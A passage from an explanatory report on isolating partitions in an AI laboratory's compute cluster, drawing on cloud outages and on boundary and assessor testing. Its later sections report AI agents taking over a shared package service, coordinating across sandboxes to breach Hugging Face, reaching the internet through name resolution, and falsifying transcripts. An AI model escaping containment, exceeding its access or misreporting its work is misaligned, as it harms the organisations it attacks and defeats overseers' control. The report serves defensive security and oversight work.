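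4. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had turned off the new check everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first.
5. In some larger regions, the restarting programs all contacted the database at once and overloaded it. One region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

Google had introduced the code in stages, but not the data that the code read. Similarly, an operator who updates code one partition at a time can still break all of them with a bad change to a shared list of firewall rules or user permissions. Google now plans to copy such data gradually, but this delays urgent changes. If the laboratory updated its four partitions an hour apart, a revoked login would still work in the last partition for three hours after the first had blocked it.

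Google also plans to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests still go through when a check breaks. That is reasonable for a quota but dangerous for a security boundary. If the laboratory's key management system can't check the custodians' approvals, it should refuse to release the weights.

### AWS, October 2025

AWS had a longer outage in its Northern Virginia region that autumn, from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day. Many of its services depend on a database called DynamoDB, which they find through name resolution. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program plans which addresses lead to the database. Three copies of a second program, each in a separate group of data centres, independently apply those plans.

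1. One copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it wrote the plan, another copy had applied a much newer one. The slow copy overwrote the new plan with its old one.
2. The other copy then carried out its usual clean-up and deleted the old plan. This removed every address for the database and left the records in a state that none of the three copies could repair.
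3. New connections to the database failed until engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m.
4. The system that manages AWS's physical servers relies on the database for regular checks, so it had lost its registrations for many servers. It now tried to renew them all, but there were so many that they expired before it could finish. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited new work, restarted parts of the system, and had every server registered again by 5:28 a.m.
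5. Network settings for new machines took until 10:36 a.m. to catch up. Machines without settings failed their health checks, and automatic failover took working capacity out of service until engineers turned it off.

The database was unreachable for a little over two and a half hours, but recovery took almost 12 more. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout. A partition that already has everything it needs running can therefore outlast a control plane failure, as long as it doesn't have to replace a server.

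The outage also affected other regions, although AWS normally keeps regions separate. Some customers couldn't sign in to AWS's management website for other regions. A data analysis service rejected some logins worldwide because it looked up user groups in Virginia. Operators can find such links before they fail by tracing each dependency to the end of its chain, as in step 2 of the mapping exercise.

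Invalid responses from a shared service can be harder to handle than no response. AWS's support website switched to another region as planned, but a system that holds account data then returned invalid responses, and the website locked out legitimate users. AWS had designed the website to bypass that system if its responses were unsuccessful, but not if they were invalid.

### Data centres leaving the grid together

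Partitions in separate buildings, each with its own generators, can still lose grid power at the same moment. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor (a surge-protection device) failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. Automatic switches repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, which caused six faults in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reports in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load switched to backup power. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* puts the number of data centres that switched at 60.

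NERC traced most of the loss to a rule in the data centres' own controls. If the voltage dips a set number of times, typically three within a minute, the site switches to backup power and stays there until staff switch it back. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at the third dip and didn't return for hours.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when part of a power line in the same area pulled loose. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, reported that about 3,800 megawatts of demand switched to backup power, the most that PJM, the regional grid operator, had experienced. When the first data centres disconnected, demand fell so sharply that the voltage rose, which caused a second group to disconnect about a minute later. The findings are preliminary. PJM reports no significant effect on the grid's reliability.

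The backup systems protected the computers, but they also made many sites dependent on generators at the same time. Two partitions with the same generator supplier or fuel contractor could then fail together. An operator can choose settings that tolerate brief voltage dips and vary them between buildings. Equipment then has to withstand more disturbances, and future grid rules may limit which settings are allowed. NERC must submit its first standards for such sites by the end of 2026, but PJM doesn't expect rules on tolerating voltage dips until 2027.

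Shared cooling can also carry failures between partitions. Google Cloud (2026) reported that a cooling failure in July 2026 interrupted three services in one zone of a European region for almost 15 hours.

### Duplicates that share a fault

When partitions depend on a shared service, operators often install a second copy of it. This protects against hardware failure, but a software fault usually affects both copies because they run the same code on the same data.

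Google Cloud (2026) reports that a London data centre in its europe-west2 region lost power this way in October 2026. The site had two utility feeds, backup generators, and a main and a standby controller to start the generators. Staff had disconnected feed B for repairs when an underground cable fault cut feed A. Both controllers ran identical logic and read the same sensors on the utility's side of feed B's open switch. That side still had voltage, so neither controller started the generators. The batteries ran out within minutes, and the main disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes.

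A backup controller needs different software and its own source of information to avoid repeating the first controller's mistake. A controller from another manufacturer might have checked whether feed B's switch was closed, but it would have made the same mistake if it had relied only on the same voltage sensors.

Two different products cost more to buy, test and maintain than one, and staff have to learn both. The SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues includes a general call for a diverse supply base, but only "where feasible". Diversity is often not feasible for accelerators, because few companies make them and moving a model's software from one make to another takes a lot of work.

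### Gateways as single points of failure

Partitioning creates new failures, most obviously at gateways, because so much traffic depends on them. OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* describes how one wrong routing rule in June 2025 sent requests to the wrong servers, so most requests to a widely used developer API failed for 13 minutes.

A gateway that is down 0.1 percent of the time interrupts traffic for about 9 hours a year. Two such gateways that fail independently would be down at the same time for about half a minute a year. If they are identical and share 5 percent of their faults, that rises to about 27 minutes.

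A second gateway from another manufacturer improves reliability but gives attackers another way in. If each product has a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use, the chance that at least one of them does is 19 percent. The operator can reduce the danger by keeping the second gateway disconnected until the first one fails, but service will then be interrupted for a few minutes.

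### When partitions lose contact

If a connection between partitions fails, each side may keep operating on records that no longer match. Suppose a custodian loses her hardware token, and the laboratory removes her from the approved list while the evaluation partition is cut off. That partition will still accept her token, so whoever finds it can give one of the two approvals needed to copy the weights.

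One remedy is to keep three copies of the list in different places and accept changes only when at least two copies can communicate. Two sides that have lost contact can't both hold a majority, so they can't make conflicting changes. However, the side without a majority can't make any changes, and the third place needs protection too. The copies must also really be in different places. During the London power failure, Google's Apigee X service had three copies of its data, but a configuration error had put two of them in the zone that lost power. The service returned errors for over seven hours.

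The laboratory can also set an expiry time, so that a partition accepts its last copy of the list for, for example, 24 hours after losing contact and then refuses all approvals. A long interruption would then stop legitimate work, and renewing everything at once afterwards could cause an overload like the one at AWS. Orders to stop a job should work without any contact. Copying the weights should require a fresh check at the moment the copy starts, rather than relying on a single check made at the beginning of the process, as AWS's slow program did.

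### Uneven patching

Partitions with separate administrators tend to install updates at different times, which leaves some exposed for longer. But installing an update everywhere at once can disable them all. In June 2025, a routine operating system update cut many of OpenAI's GPU servers off from the network, and ChatGPT's error rate peaked at about 35 percent. The update, which ran daily, had restarted the software that manages the network, according to an OpenAI explanation quoted by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes.

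A fixed order with a deadline is a reasonable compromise. The laboratory could update the agent sandbox first and the training partition last, with no partition more than a week behind. This leaves the training partition exposed for longer, on top of the patch delay that screening already causes, and someone has to record which version each partition runs.

Machines can also revert to old software by accident. During recovery in London, some of Google's virtual machines couldn't reach an external software repository in time and started with an older version. The laboratory could block machines from starting with a version it has retired, but they would then stay off until staff supplied the right version.

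### Blind spots in monitoring

An intruder who tries 30 stolen passwords in each of four partitions makes 120 attempts without triggering alarms set at 100 attempts per partition. A central monitor could add the attempts together, but if it needs software on every server, it becomes another shared service. Willison (2024) quotes OpenAI's account of a four-hour outage in December 2024, in which a new monitoring service made thousands of servers send demanding requests at once. The requests overwhelmed the control plane in most of the company's large clusters.

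Each partition can instead send the central monitor short summaries through a one-way connection, as with the records for the overseer. The summaries contain less detail, so investigators have to request the full logs from each partition's administrators, which takes time.

Monitoring can also fail along with the system it monitors. Google's public status page went down in the June 2025 outage, and the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Customers who ran their monitoring on Google's cloud lost that monitoring too. A small alarm outside the cluster, with its own power and network connection, can alert staff when regular messages from the cluster stop arriving, but it will also give false alarms whenever its own connection fails.

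### Emergency accounts

Staff need another way to access the cluster when the normal login or control plane has failed. In its December 2024 outage, OpenAI lost access to its control planes, which made the repair very slow. Recovery began as soon as engineers regained access to some of them.

A single emergency account for the whole cluster, which an operator may want after such an outage, would cross every partition boundary. If each of four partitions needs emergency access twice a year, staff would use the shared account eight times a year, and each use would expose all four partitions. Separate accounts, used with the two-person procedure described earlier, limit each exposure to one partition.

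The emergency account must also work without the services it is meant to repair. The server should check the password locally and enforce the four-hour limit with its own timer, and staff should have printed network addresses. This arrangement requires the laboratory to maintain four sets of password shares and practice regularly, and it slows the response when several partitions fail together.

The people who hold the shares can also depend on a shared service. The earlier estimate that two of the five would be available 99.3 percent of the time depends on their absences being independent. If one paging service contacts all five and is down 1 percent of the time, the figure falls to 98.3 percent. A second way of reaching them would restore most of the lost availability.

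### Slower recovery

Recovery often continues after power returns. In London, electricity returned to the computer rooms at 8:20 a.m., but it took until 1:08 p.m. for 99.5 percent of virtual machines to be healthy, partly because engineers had to repair storage that had shut down abruptly. A divided cluster has more logins, keys and approvals to restore before work can resume.

Some of these services may depend on one another to start. Suppose the storage system needs a key to unlock its disks, the key management system needs the login system, and the login system keeps its files on those disks. After a complete power failure, none of them can start. Operators can address this with a written starting order and a few machines in each partition that hold their own keys and addresses. Those local copies are extra secrets to guard and keep up to date. Only a full restart test will confirm that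 the order works.

Restarting everything at once can cause a second failure. Google's database in 2025 and AWS's server management system became overloaded this way, and OpenAI's recovery in 2024 slowed when many services tried to download data at the same time. Restarting in batches avoids this but takes longer. If the laboratory starts its 512 servers in groups of 32, ten minutes apart, the last group starts two and a half hours after the first.

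Moving work elsewhere does not always avoid the delay. When customers moved work from the failed London zone to the two neighbouring zones, those zones lacked the capacity for all of it. The laboratory has even fewer options because its customer servers are not protected well enough for unreleased models, so each partition depends on its own spares. After an outage, the laboratory should start logging and access control before loading any weights, even if customers are waiting. Otherwise the first jobs would run without a record.

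## Testing that the partitions hold

A written starting order can be wrong, and so can a network diagram or a list of administrators. The operator should look for the mistakes before anything valuable enters the partitions, with six tests in this order:

1. Compare the intended design with the live configuration.
2. Attempt every forbidden connection on every network.
3. Try to exceed the egress limit.
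4. Search a machine for leftover data after it changes hands.
5. Cut each shared service on purpose.
6. Repeat the tests after each change.

The comparison comes first because it takes little effort and shows what the later tests have to cover. Cutting services disrupts the most work, so it can wait until the partitions have passed the other tests.

### Comparing the design with the live settings

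The tester starts from the approved design and lists which partition each server should belong to on each network. For the hypothetical laboratory's 512 servers and five networks, the list has 2,560 entries. She then reads the actual settings from the switches, network cards and storage systems and investigates every difference. She reads them from the devices because the controller's database holds the planned settings, which a device may never have received. Someone who did not configure the cluster should write the expected list. If the list came from the same file used to configure the devices, a mistake in that file would appear in both the list and the settings, and the comparison would miss it.

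Vendors sell automatic checks that do part of this testing, such as NVIDIA's Continuous Security Verification for InfiniBand. It examines settings and logs, can include the partition keys, and produces a "Security Health Score" with suggested repairs. It can quickly find weak settings in a large network, but examining settings and logs doesn't involve trying a forbidden connection. A good score also doesn't show that the operator put the right servers in each partition, because a server in the wrong partition can have valid settings.

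Netris sells software that applies one definition of each tenant to the Ethernet, InfiniBand and NVLink networks and checks that the three stay consistent. This check would miss an error in the definition, because the software would apply the same error to all three networks.

### 150 connection tests

Suppose the laboratory has added two partitions to its original four, one for staging incoming data and one for holding servers that are moving between partitions. The six partitions form 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs of source and destination. Both directions need a test because a firewall may block connections opened from the training partition to the sandbox but allow those opened from the sandbox to training. Testing each ordered pair on all five networks (scale-up, scale-out, storage, user-facing and management) takes 30 × 5 = 150 tests.

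Some pairs of partitions take little work to test. If no rack contains servers from two partitions, the tester only has to confirm that no scale-up cable runs between racks. Other pairs have a permitted path between them, such as the gateway from the sandbox to the inference servers, and the tester checks that nothing else gets through.

A failed connection proves little by itself, because the target may simply have been switched off. Each test therefore needs several steps:

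1. Start a small listening program in the destination partition.
2. Connect to it from another machine in that partition, to confirm that it answers.
3. Attempt the forbidden connection, with full administrator rights on the source machine.
4. Find the record of the blocked attempt on the device that enforces the boundary.
5. Note whether an alarm went off and how long staff took to respond.

On the scale-out network, the attempt has to use RDMA, which bypasses the operating system's firewall.

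The 150 tests use one machine per partition, which is too few. If one of the 256 training servers has a wrong setting, a test from a single random server has a 0.4 percent chance of finding it. If every server tries one target in each of the five other partitions on each of the five networks, the total is 512 × 5 × 5 = 12,800 attempts. The servers can work in parallel, so at five seconds per attempt, each finishes its 25 attempts in about two minutes.

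The tester should also treat the internet as a seventh party, which brings the total to 42 ordered pairs and 210 tests. The 60 additional tests deserve priority because in each of the 2026 incidents described below, AI agents reached the internet from environments that their developers believed had no internet access.

### Paths that connection tests miss

Even if all 210 tests pass, data can still move between partitions through services that both may use:

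- **Storage.** One partition writes a file and another reads it, over connections that the design allows. The tester can leave a harmless marked file in every place the sandbox can write to, then search for it from the other partitions.
- **Update systems.** A single update server can install the same program in every partition. The tester can sign a harmless package with one partition's key and confirm that the others reject it.
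- **People.** An administrator may have accounts on both sides or reuse a key. The tester can try one partition's credentials in another, but no test will show whether someone would carry out a disk for money.

She should also look for permitted connections that together form a forbidden path, and the dependency map is a good place to start. For example, if the sandbox can reach a package store and the store can reach the internet, anyone who takes over the store can connect the sandbox to the internet.

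### Limits, leftovers and outages

To test the egress limit, the tester sends random data, because it can't be compressed and reveals nothing if the test fails. At the training partition's cap of 1 megabit per second, a gigabyte should take at least 2 hours and 13 minutes. She then sends data from the training and evaluation partitions at the same time, because they should share one limit. If the laboratory has mistakenly given each partition its own 1-megabit limit, only this joint test will reveal the mistake. She also restarts the limiting device during a transfer to see whether traffic stops or continues without a limit while the device is down.

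For the erasure test, the tester writes known patterns to a server's memory and disks, and adds a marked account to its management controller. Staff then clean the server by the normal procedure. They should not know which server is marked, or they might clean it more carefully than usual. Afterwards, the tester must search for the marks both on the server and in shared places the previous owner could write to, such as caches and package stores.

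The tester then turns off the shared services one at a time, first on a small group of machines with no sensitive data. She checks that the boundaries stay closed and that staff can still stop jobs. She should disable the monitoring too, since a failed monitor can look the same as a quiet network.

Security testers can leave openings for attackers. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes an authorised team that got into an organisation through a remote-access program left behind after another firm's security assessment. The organisation noticed early signs of the team's activity but did not act on them promptly. Testers should therefore remove their accounts, programs and temporary rules at the end of each test.

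### Repeating the tests

Gaps often appear when people make several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, according to OpenAI's technical report on its July incident. The people making these changes may not think to request a test, so the operator needs to test on a schedule as well as after known changes. If a gap opens at a random moment, a daily test finds it after about 12 hours on average, and a quarterly test after about 45 days. The connection tests can run every night, but the operator may disconnect shared services for a test only a few times a year.

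A more capable model also counts as a change, because it may find a path that its predecessor missed. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to attack its research environments regularly and check that the controls hold. These tools could test far more than people can, but the attacking models need strict containment. The July incident began in an exercise that measured how well models could hack.

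### OpenAI's July evaluations

OpenAI ran that exercise in sandboxes it believed were separate from the internet and from its own internal systems. The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

All the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. That service could reach the internet and was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through it, and about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

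OpenAI had several chances to notice. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to an evaluation but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the package service went down, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service and evaluations resumed on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July while investigating a separate alert.

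OpenAI's timeline for the rebuilt service is a good argument for persistent testing. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the service failed, but another succeeded about 35 hours later. A tester who stopped after the three failures would have reported that the boundary held.

The incident also shows why erasure tests should include shared storage. On 19 July, agents from a different model found keys and code that earlier activity had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. Cleaning only the machines the earlier agents ran on would not have removed those keys and code.

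OpenAI has since removed the package service from these environments and now requires risky code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation. It also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. The events of September also showed that an early alert is not enough.

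### Open internet access in Irregular's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 runs and found six in which its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The security company Irregular had provided the test environments. Anthropic believed that these had no internet connection and told the models so in their instructions, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

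The earliest incident dated to April, and nobody noticed until the review in late July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed either. Reading a sample of the records would probably have missed the problem, since 1,000 random runs had only a 4 percent chance of including one of the six. A single connection attempt from an affected machine would have revealed it before the first evaluation. Anthropic lists checking all internet paths in advance among the measures that could have helped. It stopped its hacking evaluations on the day the review began, and plans closer monitoring and more rigorous checks on suppliers.

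Meta disclosed a similar break-in about a week after Anthropic did. Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta says AI hacked another company's systems during testing* quotes Irregular calling the cause "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular had notified the developers in late July and considered all the cases one issue. The fourth developer was OpenAI, whose models had also run in Irregular's environments. That case was separate from the Hugging Face attack.

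Constantin argues that this was mainly a failure to manage a supplier, rather than four companies losing control of four models. That seems right about the cause. Each developer relied on the same supplier for isolation, so this was a common-cause failure. Irregular's expertise did not prevent it. Under its earlier name, Pattern Labs, the company had helped write the confidential inference design described earlier. Irregular says it is preparing a report on how to run such evaluations more safely.

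### OpenAI's training run of 20 September

OpenAI had another failure less than a month after it published its technical report. An agent in a training run was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case (its written argument that the run was safe) "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". But the environment's name-resolution service could reach the public internet, and the agent used a gap in OpenAI's filtering of that service to send questions to an outside chatbot.

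An ordinary web connection test would have passed, because OpenAI's controls blocked the agent's direct attempts. Name resolution is easy to overlook as a way out because almost every machine needs it.

The safety case also relied on monitoring to detect a successful attempt. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as planned, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's August report had said that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes. The tester should therefore measure the time from the first alarm until the job stops, and repeat the exercise at night.

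OpenAI added blocking controls at two independent layers. It also paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system with further attacks of its own.

### Failed boundaries and boundaries nobody configured

The July sandboxes had controls that refused some attempts before agents found a way around them. In Irregular's environments, the models had nothing to get around. Operators need different tests and repairs for the two situations:

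| | A boundary that failed | A boundary nobody configured |
|---|---|---|
| What was in place | A control that stopped some attempts | An open path that people believed was closed |
| What the logs contain | Refused attempts, then a success by another route | Successful connections from the first attempt |
| What finds it | Skilled attacks from inside, and monitoring | One connection attempt |
| What repairs it | A second, independent control and a faster stop | The missing control, a test before each start, and one person responsible for both |

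The September case falls between the two. OpenAI's controls on web traffic worked, but its filter for name resolution left a route open. Testing web access alone would not have found that route, but testing every service the agent could use might have.

Anthropic stresses that its models used an open path, while OpenAI's exploited an unknown flaw. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it makes its own incidents look milder, but the published facts support it. The distinction helps in choosing a repair but is a poor measure of harm, since the open path did not reduce the harm to the organisations that the models broke into.

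Passing the connection tests is good evidence that someone configured a boundary, but much weaker evidence that the boundary would withstand a determined attacker. The operator therefore also needs skilled testers who are free to choose their own methods.

### Evidence for an outside assessor

An assessor should ask for evidence that people produce in front of her or that the operator can't easily alter:

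- The approved design, the live settings exported while she watches, and an explanation of every difference.
- A full run of the connection tests in her presence. If one of the 210 connections is open, a random sample of 20 has only about a 10 percent chance of including it.
- Egress readings from a counter that the partition's administrators can't change, with a total for all copies of the weights.
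- The results of erasure tests on servers that she chose.
- The times at which alarms went off, staff acknowledged them and the activity stopped.
- A list of shared services and permitted connections, with a named owner for each.
- Every change since the last test, and every incident and near miss, including alerts that staff decided not to act on.
- Test results for any environment that a supplier runs, because a contract or a supplier's assurance doesn't show that a connection is closed.

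Agents may falsify records from inside a sandbox, so the assessor should compare those records with logs from switches and other devices the agents can't reach. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it reviewed, though only on a small scale.

The assessor should also agree on her scope, access and right to publish before she starts. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Because they had so much material, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR says its report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions, and it praised OpenAI's openness. But an assessor who has to approve a partition needs to examine the controls and planned repairs, which were outside METR's assignment. The Decoder's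 *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether a developer's planned fixes address the root causes, and expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

Existing standards don't yet give the assessor a complete checklist. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues treats a model that tries to escape as a kind of insider threat, but its current version has no measures specific to such models. The assessor should therefore add tests that start inside the agent sandbox, with the agents' tools and permissions.

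Minor faults, such as a missing record of a harmless change, can justify approval with a deadline for repair. She should refuse approval if any of these is true:

- A forbidden connection to sensitive assets is open.
- The operator has assumed that an important boundary works and has not tested it, or will not allow a test.
- One person or account can copy the weights and remove the evidence.
- Staff can't stop a job within the agreed time.
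- A serious incident has no established cause, or the operator has repaired the known route without looking for others.

A refusal that idled all 4,096 of the laboratory's accelerators for two weeks would cost about $2.8 million, assuming a price of $2 per accelerator-hour. But the assessor can usually limit a refusal to the affected partition. If the evaluation partition fails its erasure test, for example, she can forbid the laboratory to load unreleased weights there until it passes, while customers continue to use the inference servers.
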